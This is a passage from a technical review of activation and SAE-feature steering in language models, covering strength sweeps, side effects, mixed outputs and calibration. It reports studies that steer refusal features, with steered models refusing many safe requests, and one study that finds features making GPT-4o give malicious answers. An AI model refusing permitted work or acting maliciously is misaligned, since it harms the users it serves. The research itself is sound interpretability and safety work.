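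Steering with more features helped less than the experimenters had expected. They found 19 features about the tower across seven layers and kept the eight in layers 11, 15, 19 and 23. They set all eight strengths at once using Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to noisy results to choose the next setting to try. Compared with steering one feature, steering two or eight improved fluency and instruction following, slightly lowered the concept grade, and raised the combined score only marginally. The features may be redundant, or the search may have missed the best combination because the score is so noisy.

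Templeton and colleagues clamped the Golden Gate Bridge feature to 10 times its maximum and got coherent text, whereas strengths above 20 in Llama, about four times the maximum, almost always produced gibberish. This difference is still unexplained, though units could account for part of it. In Llama, ten times the feature's maximum of 4.77 is about three times the activation norm at layer 15. If the bridge feature's maximum was small compared with the norm of Claude 3 Sonnet's activations, ten times that maximum would have been a much smaller change relative to the norm.

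### AxBench and the disagreement over clamping

The Eiffel Tower study took its grading scheme from *AxBench*, in which Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) steered two Gemma 2 models toward 500 concepts at each of four layers. For each concept they tried 14 steering factors, where a factor of 1 means adding the feature's maximum activation. They tested each factor on ten instructions, with responses of up to 128 tokens. They chose the factor with the best combined score on five of the instructions and reported its score on the other five.

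| Method | Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 31 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 | 0.543 |
| Difference-of-means vector | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 | 0.165 |

ReFT-r1 is Wu and colleagues' own method, which trains one direction on labelled examples both to detect a concept and to steer toward it.

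SAE features in AxBench scored, on average, 18% of what prompting scored. The Eiffel Tower study reached 26%, using a concept with an unmistakable feature that the experimenters had picked by hand. The two results are therefore closer relative to prompting than in raw score (0.165 and 0.44). Some of AxBench's low scores are probably due to the choice of features, since Wu and colleagues took concepts from automatic labels that often describe single tokens, and Arad and colleagues later got much better results by filtering for features that affect the output. Some steering strengths must also have been poorly chosen, because each of the 14 candidate factors was judged on only five responses.

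In AxBench, instruction following fell steadily with every method as the factor increased. The concept grade rose and then fell at the earlier layers, but mostly kept rising at the later ones, so the top of the range there depends mainly on how much loss of instruction following one accepts. Wu and colleagues also plotted the two grades against each other over all factors. ReFT-r1 had the highest curve at all four layers, meaning that it reached the highest concept grade for a given level of instruction following. A better direction in the same layer can therefore extend the range, so the narrow range of SAE features is partly due to the directions themselves.

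AxBench's main results come from adding a steering vector, but Wu and colleagues also tested clamping. The Eiffel Tower experimenters found clamping more effective than adding on Llama, and they cite Wu and colleagues' test as finding it less effective on Gemma.

Under the clamping formula, clamping a feature to a value never pushes harder than adding that value, and it pushes less on tokens where the text is already about the tower. The experimenters suggest, among other explanations, that this could prevent overshoot once the model has started on the subject. But less overshoot should also have improved fluency, and the improvement was in the concept grade.

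They also suggest that clamping overrides features that suppress the tower. To do that, the clamp would sometimes have to add more of $d$ than addition does. This is possible only if the clamp fixes the total amount of $d$ in the stream, which may be negative, rather than the encoder's activation.

Strength may also matter, because AxBench's factors include values around and below 1, where clamping adds little to a feature that is already strongly active, or even weakens it. The Llama comparison tested one concept at one strength, which the experimenters had tuned for addition, so it is weak evidence about clamping in general. Testing both methods over a range of strengths on the feature in question would be a better way to choose between them.

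### Sweeps that turn back

The rise and fall seen in the Eiffel Tower study is common. Bas and Novak (2025, *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, also titled *What Can We Actually Steer?*) tested 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, from double spacing to psychopathy to imitating Marie Curie. They steered with difference-of-means vectors at layer 15, using coefficients from 1 to 20, and had GPT-4.1 grade trait expression, coherence and relevance from 0 to 100. As the coefficient increased, trait expression usually rose and then fell, and coherence and relevance approached zero at the largest coefficients. A few behaviours, mostly formatting, benefited from stronger steering.

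How far steering could move a behaviour depended on the type of behaviour. For personality traits, steering reached an average trait score of 90.8, compared with 87.9 for prompting the same model. For public figures, it reached only 51.4, compared with 89.1 for prompting. Bas and Novak conclude that steering can amplify a disposition but can't supply the knowledge needed to play a particular person. How the types rank is less certain, because they also describe persona archetypes and formatting as reaching the highest peaks in the sweep, above personality traits.

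Coherence averaged 49.3 over all steered trials, compared with about 88 for prompting, and relevance averaged 44.0, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for the two prompted models. A high trait score from steering may therefore come from text that falls below a reasonable quality floor, which would put it outside the usable range. Bas and Novak also found that vectors made from more examples could be used with larger coefficients before quality collapsed. A researcher can't widen the range of an SAE feature in this way, because its direction is fixed once training ends.

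The refusal sweep in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* uses single SAE features, one in Qwen3-1.7B and one in Qwen3-4B. The table compares refusal rates without steering to those at a strength of about 0.3 to 0.5, where refusal of unsafe requests is near its peak. XSTest contains both dangerous requests and harmless ones that sound dangerous, WildGuard includes disguised requests, and the mixed set combines ordinary instructions with harmful ones from several collections.

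| Model and test set | Unsafe requests refused | Change | Safe requests refused | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, XSTest | 59.5% → 76.0% | +16.5 | 4.4% → 9.6% | +5.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, WildGuard | 26.3% → 40.1% | +13.8 | 4.3% → 18.3% | +14.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, mixed set | 41.7% → 66.7% | +25.0 | 0.9% → 10.6% | +9.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, XSTest | 68.5% → 95.0% | +26.5 | 3.2% → 51.6% | +48.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, WildGuard | 40.5% → 54.9% | +14.4 | 4.4% → 30.7% | +26.3 |
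| Qwen3-4B, mixed set | 76.0% → 93.0% | +17.0 | 0.8% → 28.5% | +27.7 |

In the larger model, refusals of safe requests rose by more percentage points than refusals of unsafe ones on all three sets, although the unsafe rates had less room to rise. The experiment aimed to make the model refuse everything, so this counts as partial success. For a developer who wants a safer assistant, it is a drawback, and a limit on refusals of safe requests would end the usable steering range well before the peak.

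The collapse of refusals beyond the peak is hard to interpret because a response counts as a refusal only if it contains a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", so gibberish counts as compliance. Steering Qwen3-4B with a random feature also reduced refusals of unsafe XSTest requests, from 68.5% to 2.3%. This suggests that the disturbance alone removes most refusals and that the refusal feature has to overcome this effect. The sweep does not measure coherence, so it cannot be used to work out a reachable range.

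The unit of strength is also unclear. The paper's formula adds $\alpha$ times the decoder direction. If that direction has length 1, a strength of 0.5 would be about 0.03% of the norm that Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen measured in Qwen3-1.7B, far too small to have such an effect. The strength is more likely a fraction of the norm, which would put the peak close to the half-norm optimum in the Eiffel Tower study.

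### Costs that fluency does not show

Text can remain fluent while the model becomes worse at other tasks. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, measured this in Microsoft's small model Phi-3 Mini. They identified the features active while the model refused to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail, clamped each candidate to 12, and kept feature #22373, which had the strongest and most consistent effect on refusals. They then tested the steered model on general benchmarks, including MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, and GSM8K, which contains school-level mathematics problems. The last column shows an unsteered model with a system prompt about safety.

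| Measure | Unsteered | Clamped to 10 | Clamped to 12 | System prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe WildGuard requests refused | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% | 69.5% |
| Safe WildGuard requests refused | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% | 18.1% |
| MMLU accuracy | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% | 68.0% |
| GSM8K accuracy | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% | 83.5% |

Refusal rates on both safe and unsafe requests rose steadily with the clamp value, so the feature would pass a test for monotonicity. The damage came in the last step, from 10 to 12, which raised refusals by 5 points on unsafe requests and 28 points on safe ones, and lowered MMLU by 23 points and GSM8K by 34. Below 10, the text often didn't change at all, so the feature has a narrow usable range and offers little graded control.

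O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among the benchmark answers, so refusals don't explain the lost accuracy. Accuracy fell in every MMLU category, including mathematics, and the steered model was strongly biased towards answer C. Steering also did damage with a feature unrelated to refusal and in a model other than Phi-3. With a philosophy feature, the losses were in some cases larger, and the model wrote that Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, clamping a refusal feature to 2.5 raised refusals of unsafe WildGuard requests from 60% to 80% and lowered GSM8K accuracy from 79% to 61%.

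In these results, which clamp values qualify depends heavily on the choice of $Q$ and the floor. If $Q$ is GSM8K accuracy and the floor is 60%, a clamp of 10 qualifies and refusals of unsafe requests can reach 91%. With a floor of 75%, neither clamp value qualifies. If $Q$ measures only fluency, both values might qualify.

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) covers features related to social bias in a much larger model, Claude 3 Sonnet. Moderate steering could change the model's answers without much loss of capability, but the losses grew outside that range. Some features also affected kinds of bias that their labels didn't mention, which a developer checking only the intended bias would have missed. Every other model in this section has 14 billion parameters or fewer, and Claude 3 Sonnet dates from early 2024, so the width of the usable range could be quite different in the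 frontier models of 2026.

Part of the cost comes from the way the push is made. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, define the damage as the average squared change along directions $u$ that the user didn't mean to alter. For plain addition, where $h' - h = \alpha d$, their definition gives

$$D(\alpha) = \mathbb{E}\big[(u \cdot \alpha d)^2\big] = \alpha^2\, d^{\top} \Sigma\, d, \qquad \Sigma = \mathbb{E}\big[u u^{\top}\big]$$

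Doubling the strength therefore quadruples the damage. The factor $d^{\top}\Sigma d$ varies between directions, so steering with one feature can do far more damage than steering with another at the same strength. Since nobody can list every meaningful direction, Nguyen and colleagues estimate $\Sigma$ from the model's activations on ordinary text. Under this estimate, disturbing the directions that the model uses heavily does the most damage.

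In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, this measure of damage correlated with accuracy at below −0.9 on each of six benchmarks. Nguyen and colleagues then searched for the least damaging vector among all those with the original length and the same alignment to $d$. In Gemma-2-9B, steering by plain addition to a success rate of 30 to 40% reduced performance by 10 to 20%. Across their experiments, the new method improved accuracy by up to 20% over addition at the same success rate. They didn't steer with SAE features, but the definition doesn't depend on where $d$ comes from.

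### Predicting side effects before steering

Measuring these side effects takes a full sweep for every feature, so it would be useful to predict them without steering. Duan tried to do this from statistics including how crowded a feature's decoder direction is, how often the feature is active together with others, and how widely its direction spreads over the output tokens. Duan measured the side effect by adding one unit of the feature's direction and counting the features at a later layer whose activation changed by more than 0.05.

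For features left out of the fit, the rank correlation between predictions and this number was 0.63 in Llama-3.1-8B, 0.61 in Pythia-70M, 0.56 in GPT-2 and 0.38 in Gemma-2-2B. The best single predictor was crowding in GPT-2 and the spread over output tokens in Llama and Pythia. A rule learned on one model may therefore fail on another, and a developer would have to steer with a few hundred features to fit a new rule.

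Duan then used the predictions to choose features and tested those features on new passages. For each one, Duan divided the number of later features it disturbed by the size of its effect on the output. In Llama, this ratio was 26% lower for features predicted to be clean than for those predicted to be messy (0.209 against 0.281). The difference was 13% in GPT-2, 4% in Gemma and about 4% in Pythia, where it was within the noise.

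Duan didn't measure the quality of generated text, and a disturbed feature doesn't necessarily make an answer worse. Duan also used a small steering strength. In GPT-2, the only model in which Duan varied the strength, the advantage of the cleaner features held at 0.5 and 1 but weakened at 2. The method can help decide which features to sweep first, but finding the strength at which a feature's text breaks down still requires the sweep.

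## Why do mixed outputs keep a score below its maximum?

At a single steering strength, some responses may show the behaviour clearly while others look unsteered and others have broken down. The behaviour score averages over all of them. With $\pi$ for the share of responses in each group and $\mu$ for the group's mean score,

$$S(\alpha) = \pi_s\mu_s + \pi_u\mu_u + \pi_b\mu_b, \qquad \pi_s + \pi_u + \pi_b = 1$$

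where $s$, $u$ and $b$ stand for steered, unsteered and broken. Suppose steered responses score 90 out of 100, unsteered ones 5 and broken ones 0. If the shares are 70, 20 and 10%, the mean is 64. Stronger steering might change the shares to 60, 5 and 35%, which lowers the mean to 54. The drop looks as if the behaviour has become weaker, but every successful response still scores 90.

With these group scores, the formula simplifies to $S = 90 - 85\pi_u - 90\pi_b$. Increasing the steering strength raises the mean only while it converts unsteered responses faster than it breaks others. In the example, the unsteered share fell by 15 points, which raised the mean by about 13, but the broken share rose by 25 points, which lowered it by 22.5.

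The mean reaches 90 only if some strength steers every response without breaking any, and such a strength may not exist. Suppose each response starts to show the behaviour at one threshold and breaks down at a higher one. Across responses, the two thresholds are normally distributed with means of 8 and 11, each with a standard deviation of 1.5. At strength 9.5, 16% of responses are still unsteered and 16% have already broken down, so the mean is 62, which is about the highest that any strength can produce. If breakdown came at 14 on average, the best mean would be 86.

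In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured these shares directly, though they steered with difference-of-means vectors and linear classifiers instead of SAE features. They steered three models of 1.7 to 3 billion parameters toward 150 concepts, from emojis to the persona of a caring peer, on 50 prompts. A judge model labelled 1.4 million responses as under-steered, successful or over-steered. As strength increased, the under-steered share fell steadily, the over-steered share rose steadily, and the successful share rose and then fell. The success rate averaged 11 to 23% over all strengths, depending on the model and method. That average includes strengths that were much too weak or too strong, but success was low across the whole range.

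SAE features show a similar trade-off. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), stronger steering with language features made text in the target language more likely, but it also produced more text that was incoherent or partly coherent.

Fan and colleagues' totals are mixed partly because they pool 150 concepts, whose usable strengths differ widely. Outputs from a single feature can still be mixed because they differ between responses to the same prompt, between prompts, or within a response.

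### Different responses to one prompt

The same prompt at the same strength can give a steered response once and an unsteered one the next time, because a language model samples its tokens and each token affects the ones after it.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen amplified a Llama-3.1-8B feature associated with AI capabilities. At a coefficient of 10, the feature's vocabulary appeared in 50 to 80% of responses to practical prompts, such as a request for a soup recipe. By their repetition and variety test, 83% of the responses were intact, so broken text can't account for all the responses that lacked the vocabulary. When they suppressed three Qwen features together, invented codes appeared in only 4 of 12 soup recipes, which shows that damage can also vary between responses to the same prompt.

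When a single prompt produces mixed outputs, its score is the probability, say 60%, that the next response will show the behaviour. Increasing the steering strength changes this probability.

The outcome is partly predictable after a few tokens. Fan and colleagues trained a classifier that compares the model's activity with and without steering over at most the first six generated tokens. For difference-of-means vectors, its macro-F1 (an accuracy measure that gives the three labels equal weight) was about 0.80 for concepts in its training data and 0.72 for new ones. This doesn't show that the early tokens decide the outcome, because the classifier can also infer the steering strength. The dataset can't settle this either, because its size implies one response per combination of model, method, concept, prompt and strength, with no repeated samples to compare.

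### Prompts with different thresholds

Suppose each prompt switches abruptly at its own threshold, so that none of its responses show the behaviour below that strength and all of them do above it. If the thresholds are normally distributed with a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 1.5, the share of responses showing the behaviour, averaged over prompts, is 16% at strength 6.5, 50% at 8 and 84% at 9.5. The average follows a smooth S-shaped curve, although each prompt jumps from 0% to 100%.

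A setting of 50% on this curve means that half the responses show the full behaviour, not that each response shows half as much of it. This is acceptable for some uses, such as when a company wants half its answers to end with a question. But a user who wants a slightly more formal tone gets either the old tone or a very formal one. The steepness of the curve reflects only how much the thresholds vary, so it doesn't show how gradually the model responds. Halving the thresholds' standard deviation would make the curve twice as steep at its midpoint.

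The S-curves that Taimeskhanov and colleagues measured on real models could reflect a mix of responses with and without the concept. Each point averages yes-or-no labels, so it gives the share of responses in which the judge found the concept. The curve would look much the same whether the concept grew gradually within each response or appeared all at once.

There is some direct evidence that thresholds differ between prompts. The Eiffel Tower feature dominated the answer to "Who are you?" at a strength that had no obvious effect on the answer to a request for business ideas. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, which doesn't use SAE features, answers to a forced-choice personality test changed in steps as strength increased, partly because the test only allowed fixed options. Fan and colleagues found that usable strengths varied between prompts, though less than between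 concepts.

A model's text can switch abruptly even when the model is changing gradually. Taimeskhanov and colleagues point out that a concept's tokens can become more likely while remaining too rare to appear in samples. Suppose the probability of a concept word rises from 0.0001% to 0.01% per token. If each token is an independent draw, the word still appears in only 2% of 200-token responses. Another hundredfold increase, to 1% per token, raises that to 87%. A steady rise in the word's log-probability would therefore look like a threshold to someone who reads only the outputs.

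### Recovery in the middle of a response

One response can also contain both behaviours. Sometimes this is appropriate, as when models steered with the language features wrote code comments in the target language but kept the programming syntax in English. In other cases the model drops the steered topic partway through, even though the steering continues.

McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, studied this in five models from the Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families. They asked 38 practical questions, such as how to organise a closet, and added the direction of one unrelated SAE feature at every generated token. A judge model split each response into attempts wherever the steered model openly started again, for example with "wait, that's not right". The judge graded each attempt from 0 to 100 for answering the question and avoiding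 the feature's topic, so a high score means that steering failed, the reverse of a behaviour score.

For each feature, McKenzie and colleagues searched for the steering strength at which first attempts scored about 30 on average, and called this the threshold. The individual scores were bimodal, with most responses either largely on topic or completely derailed. If on-topic attempts score 90, about what these models score without steering, and derailed ones score 0, an average of 30 means that a third of the responses stayed on topic and the rest derailed. The scores pool prompts and repeated samples, so they don't show how much of the split comes from differences between prompts and how much from variation between samples of the same prompt.

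At these strengths, Llama-3.3-70B restarted its answer in 7.4% of 4,877 responses, and in 3.8% of all responses the last attempt scored higher than the first. In the four smaller models, such improvements stayed below 1%. Without steering, none of 7,892 responses contained a restart. Because only Llama-3.3-70B showed the effect at a substantial rate, its size, architecture and training could each explain it.

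In one example, McKenzie and colleagues asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate a probability while steering it with a feature for body positions. The model began by writing about standing, sitting and lying, which scored 0. It then wrote that it had made a mistake and gave a mostly correct explanation, which scored 75 but still included an out-of-place reference to Snell's law, from optics. A single score for the whole response would not show this improvement.

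Recoveries were most common at a steering strength about 0.3 standard deviations below the threshold, where the standard deviation is that of the thresholds across features. This is plausible, since weaker steering gives the model little to correct and stronger steering prevents a coherent correction. But the exact position of the peak is uncertain, because the sweep had only about 226 responses at each of ten strengths. At the peak, roughly six responses (2.7%) contained a restart, and roughly two (1.0%) contained a successful one.

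A model that recovers may be detecting the interference in its own activity, or it may be reacting to the off-topic text it has written. McKenzie and colleagues tested the second, simpler explanation by having the unsteered model continue the first 500 to 2,000 characters of steered responses. It corrected itself in 7.0 to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of these corrections improved the score. Under continued steering, the model corrected itself in only 2 to 3% of responses to the same prompts, and about half of the corrections succeeded. Off-topic text alone can therefore trigger a correction, and steering appears to make corrections rarer and less successful.

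The reason the response stays on topic afterwards is less clear. For 447 recoveries, McKenzie and colleagues used a separate relevance score to compare three texts written under steering. A response with no prefix scored 8.7. A continuation of an on-topic passage, matched in length to the text after the model's own correction, scored 30.4. The text that followed the correction scored 54.5. They conclude that recent on-topic text explains about half of the improvement and that something else must explain the rest. However, the 447 cases include only successful corrections, while the other two texts were new attempts that could succeed or fail. This selection could account for part of the remaining gap.

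The increase from 8.7 to 30.4 also helps explain why responses to one prompt split into groups. Even under the same steering, text that starts on topic is more likely to stay on topic.

Other experiments changed how often the model recovered. Switching off 26 features associated with self-correction reduced successful recoveries from 3.8% to 2.8%, whereas switching off random features of similar activity did not reduce them. Telling the model to stop if it noticed itself going off topic raised restarts from 7.4% to 31.7% and successful recoveries to 14.8%. Directions made from Wikipedia articles gave a recovery rate of 3.6%, so the effect isn't specific to SAE features. (The SAE for Llama-3.3-70B came from layer 50, but the steering took place at layer 33, where the features may not have quite the meaning their labels suggest.)

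These rates count only explicit restarts, so a response that drifts back to the question without one counts as a single attempt. McKenzie and colleagues tried a second judge prompt that looked for silent recoveries, but it was unreliable. Responses that it rated at least 8 out of 10 for recovery averaged 3.3 from a human rater. Some had never left the topic, and others were in another language. The true share of responses that change course is therefore unknown.

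Explicit recoveries alone can't explain a low ceiling. In the opening example, if 3.8% of responses dropped from 90 to 5 because the model recovered, the mean would fall by only about 3 points. The effect of recoveries should also depend on the feature. McKenzie and colleagues chose concrete features unrelated to the question because models have difficulty recognising abstract steering as abnormal. A feature for a formal tone, for example, gives the model less to correct.

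### How the scoring rule moves the ceiling

When the same model is steered with the same feature, the behaviour can appear to level off at different strengths depending on how it is scored. Suppose each response has ten sentences, and stronger steering raises the chance that any one of them mentions the concept, independently of the others. The last column assumes a judge that gives a score of 1 if one or two sentences mention the concept and 2 if three or more do.

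| Strength | Share of sentences with the concept | Responses with any mention | Mean grade from 0 to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5% | 40% | 0.41 |
| 7 | 10% | 65% | 0.72 |
| 8 | 30% | 97% | 1.59 |
| 9 | 50% | 100% | 1.94 |
| 10 | 80% | 100% | 2.00 |

The share of responses with any mention almost reaches its maximum by strength 8, and the mean grade almost reaches its maximum by strength 9, but the share of sentences with a mention is still rising at strength 10. The strength that corresponds to a 50% setting also depends on the score. It is between 6 and 7 if one mention is enough, and 9 if the score is the share of sentences.

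Counting how often the behaviour occurs avoids early saturation but can give damaged text a high score. For example, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen got repetitive responses full of introspective words from Qwen's AI-disclaimer feature at +500.

The order of averaging matters when several grades go into one score. Arad and colleagues average the grades for concept, fluency and instruction following over five instructions, then take the harmonic mean of the three averages. Suppose half the responses get 2 for concept and 0 for the other two grades, and the other half get 0 for concept and 2 for the other two. All three averages are 1, so the combined score is 1 out of 2, although every response fails on at least one grade. Taking the harmonic mean for each response and then averaging gives 0. Averaging the grades first always gives a score at least as high as the other order, and the difference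 is largest when the outputs are mixed.

Other scoring rules hide the mixing completely. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) scores each of 512 concepts on five questions, using yes-or-no judgments from a judge model. It keeps the best result for each question over all the steering coefficients and averages the five. A concept can therefore get a perfect score even if no coefficient works for more than one question. This rule measures whether steering can succeed on each question at some coefficient, but a user who must choose one coefficient for all prompts would do worse.

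In the opening example, dropping only the incoherent responses before computing the score would give a mean of 71 at the lower strength and 83 at the higher one, while the mean over all responses falls from 64 to 54. Both means are useful as long as the share of dropped responses appears next to them.

### Telling the sources apart

The simplest way to tell graded behaviour from mixed outputs is to plot a histogram of response scores at each strength. If the behaviour is graded, the scores form one cluster that moves up the scale as strength increases. If the outputs are mixed, the scores form clusters near the bottom and top, and responses shift from the lower cluster to the upper one. This test works only if the score has intermediate values, because a yes-or-no label gives two clusters whatever the model does.

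A histogram doesn't show whether the clusters come from different prompts or from repeated samples of the same prompt. To find out, a researcher needs several responses per prompt and a breakdown of the variance between and within prompts. The table shows four ways to get a mean of 50 on a scale from 0 to 100.

| What happens at this strength | Variance between prompts | Variance between responses to one prompt | Variance between segments of one response |
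|---|---|---|---|
| Every segment scores 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Half the prompts score 100, half score 0 | 2,500 | 0 | 0 |
| For each prompt, half the responses score 100 and half score 0 | 0 | 2,500 | 0 |
| In each response, half the segments score 100 and half score 0 | 0 | 0 | 2,500 |

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) provides the notation for the first split. It writes each score as an overall mean, plus the amount by which that question's own mean differs from it, plus a random part:

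$$s_{ij} = \mu + \delta_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $i$ indexes prompts and $j$ indexes responses. $\mathrm{Var}(\delta)$ is the variance between prompts, and $\mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon)$ is the variance within them. With $m$ responses per prompt, the variance of the observed prompt averages includes an extra $\mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon)/m$, which has to be subtracted before concluding that prompts differ.

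For yes-or-no scores, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) offers a model with a single parameter for the spread. It groups questions by task, but the same model works for responses grouped by prompt. Each prompt has its own success rate $\theta_i$, drawn from a beta distribution with mean $\theta$:

$$\theta_i \sim \mathrm{Beta}\big(d\theta,\; d(1-\theta)\big), \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\theta_i) = \frac{\theta(1-\theta)}{d+1}$$

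With a mean of 50% and $d = 100$, most prompts have a success rate between 45 and 55%, while at the same mean with $d = 0.1$, most are within a few points of 0 or 100%. A fit to the counts for each prompt can therefore distinguish prompts that switch at different strengths from prompts that all give mixed responses.

Both models describe one strength at a time. *Don't Ask* (2026) steers along probe directions and records a model's numeric ratings. It fits several strengths together and gives each conversation its own steering slope. If the slopes vary widely, the average slope describes individual conversations poorly. A straight line through three strengths can't locate a threshold, though, so finding one would require testing more strengths and fitting a curve.

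Detecting changes within a response requires scoring its parts separately. *VERS* (2026), which steers reasoning models with vectors that don't come from an SAE, scores paragraphs by their position in the answer. Steering reduced the share of sixth to tenth paragraphs that began with an expression of doubt from 41.8% to 0.4%, and the effect did not fade later in the answers. But averaging by position can turn abrupt switches into a smooth curve, so researchers also have to inspect the scores of single responses. If the steering effect stops after two paragraphs in one response and after eight in another, the average shows a gradual decline.

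Noise from the judge model can look like mixing. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had judge models repeat their grading and attributed 44.7% of the variance in scores to noise within questions. That share will differ for other judges and tasks, but judge scores were also very noisy in the Eiffel Tower study. Grading the same response several times measures this noise, and averaging the grades reduces it.

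The remedy depends on whether responses vary between prompts or between samples from the same prompt. If they vary between prompts, any single strength will be too weak for some prompts and too strong for others, so the strength has to vary with the prompt or the type of prompt. That won't help if the same prompt gives both steered and unsteered responses at one strength. In that case, a developer can generate several responses and keep one that passes a check, or lower the sampling temperature. At temperature zero the response is normally the same each time, though it may be the wrong one. An early predictor like Fan and colleagues' could reduce the computation needed to generate several responses by stopping each one after a few tokens if it is likely to fail.

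One way to address variation within a response is to adjust the steering strength from token to token. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) compares methods by how much of the concept's direction each token's activation contains after steering. Methods that solve for a fixed amount at every token had almost no spread, while others matched the same average with a wide spread. Clamping an SAE feature similarly aims for a fixed amount at each token. But a constant amount inside the model doesn't guarantee constant behaviour in the text, since Llama-3.3-70B could return to the question even while the same steering continued at every token. If the text starts well and then breaks down, it is more natural to weaken the steering as the response goes on, which *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* suggests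 trying for language features.

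## How is the strength set to reach a target level?

Researchers use the word "calibration" for three tasks. The first is to find the strongest effect a feature can have while the text stays acceptable. The second is to bring every feature to the same fixed threshold, so that comparisons between features are fair. The third is to reach a chosen level, such as half of all answers ending with a question.

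These tasks require different measurements. To find the strongest acceptable effect, a researcher mainly needs to know where text quality falls below the coherence floor. A fixed threshold requires one point on the response curve, the strength at which the score $S(\alpha)$ equals a given value $t$. Only a freely chosen level requires inverting the whole curve, so that a developer can look up

$$\alpha_t = S^{-1}(t)$$

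for any $t$ a user might request.

Inverting the curve gives a strength only for levels within the reachable range, and gives a single strength only where the curve is monotonic. For Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's "AI self-disclaimer" feature, steering in either direction made disclaimers rarer, and linear interpolation between the measured rates gives 50% at two strengths, about −660 and about +350. The text at those two strengths would probably differ a good deal, since positive steering also changed the model's voice. A developer therefore has to choose one monotonic stretch of the curve and fit only that.

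### Steering as hard as the text allows

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for SAE features that made GPT-4o give malicious answers. They steered with each of 1,000 candidates at 0.4 times the typical size of the layer's activations and kept the 40 with the largest effect. They tested these at 15 strengths, from 0.05 to 0.75, and for each feature chose the highest strength that kept incoherent responses to 10% or less. They used the same rule with negative strengths to suppress malicious answers in models that already gave them.

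The two rounds tested 1,600 combinations of feature and strength, compared with 15,000 for a full grid over all 1,000 features. However, the first round could eliminate a feature that needs a strength of 0.6 to show any effect, or one whose steered text already breaks down at 0.4.

The rule sets the strength from the incoherence rate alone, so it finds the strongest effect only if the behaviour score is still rising at the 10% limit. Noise also biases the choice upward. With 100 responses per strength, a strength with a true incoherence rate of 15% has a 10% chance of passing, and the rule selects the highest strength that passes, even if it passed by chance. Fitting a curve that never decreases to the incoherence rates before applying the limit would reduce this problem.

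Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, steered two 8-billion-parameter reasoning models toward strategies such as backtracking or restating the problem. To set the strength, they started at a raw coefficient of 15 for each validation sample and lowered it in steps of 1 until the output stopped repeating itself. They used the average of the resulting strengths on the test set. Judge models found the strategy more explicit with steering than without it in 76% of tests on competition mathematics and 87% of those on science questions.

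Averaging the highest safe strengths across prompts is questionable. If they are 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14 for five prompts, the average of 10 is too strong for two of them. A low percentile would protect more of the prompts but weaken the effect on the rest. The check covers only repetition, so other kinds of incoherent text can pass.

Tan, He and colleagues (2026), in *SAEScientist-Bench*, include the behaviour in the choice. Their benchmark measures how well AI agents can find the best SAE feature for a concept, such as weather forecasts, in Gemma-2-9B. Each of the 20 tasks has a reference feature with a fixed strength, and these strengths range from 45 to 240. When an agent submits a different feature, the evaluation software tries it at 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1.25 and 1.5 times the reference strength, on five prompts each, and filters the results in three stages:

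1. At least 90% of the responses must be free of breakdown. With five prompts, this means all five.
2. Among the strengths that remain, the software keeps the one whose responses most often contain keywords for the concept.
3. If two strengths do equally well on the keywords, it takes the smaller one.

If no strength passes the first stage, the software tries four smaller ones, down to a sixteenth of the reference. The chosen strength then stays fixed for 20 new instructions.

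Choosing the strength with the best keyword score avoids overshooting a peak, but five prompts are too few to check reliably for breakdown. A strength at which 30% of responses break down passes all five checks 17% of the time. On the task about property listings, a judge model marked 32.5% of the final outputs as degenerate for one submitted feature and 52.5% for another, far above the filter's intended 10% limit. Part of the gap may arise because the judge also counted badly truncated text as degenerate, and these outputs stopped after 64 tokens.

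One can also fix the text quality and search for the strength that produces it. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, did this to compare steering methods at equal coherence, using directions that don't come from an SAE. They began with strengths from 0 to 10 and tested the midpoint. If the average coherence was above the target, for example 80 out of 100, they continued in the upper half of the interval, and otherwise in the lower half. Ten such steps narrow the interval to less than 0.01. They then estimated the trait score at exactly 80 by interpolating between the scores measured at the closest coherence levels above and below it.

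The trait score depends heavily on the target coherence. For a difference-of-means vector in Llama-3.2-3B, the average trait score was 46.1 at a coherence of 80 but 28.9 at the higher coherence of prompted responses. With some methods, the trait score and coherence both fell at large strengths. If the target coherence is in that range, weaker steering would give more of the trait and more coherent text.

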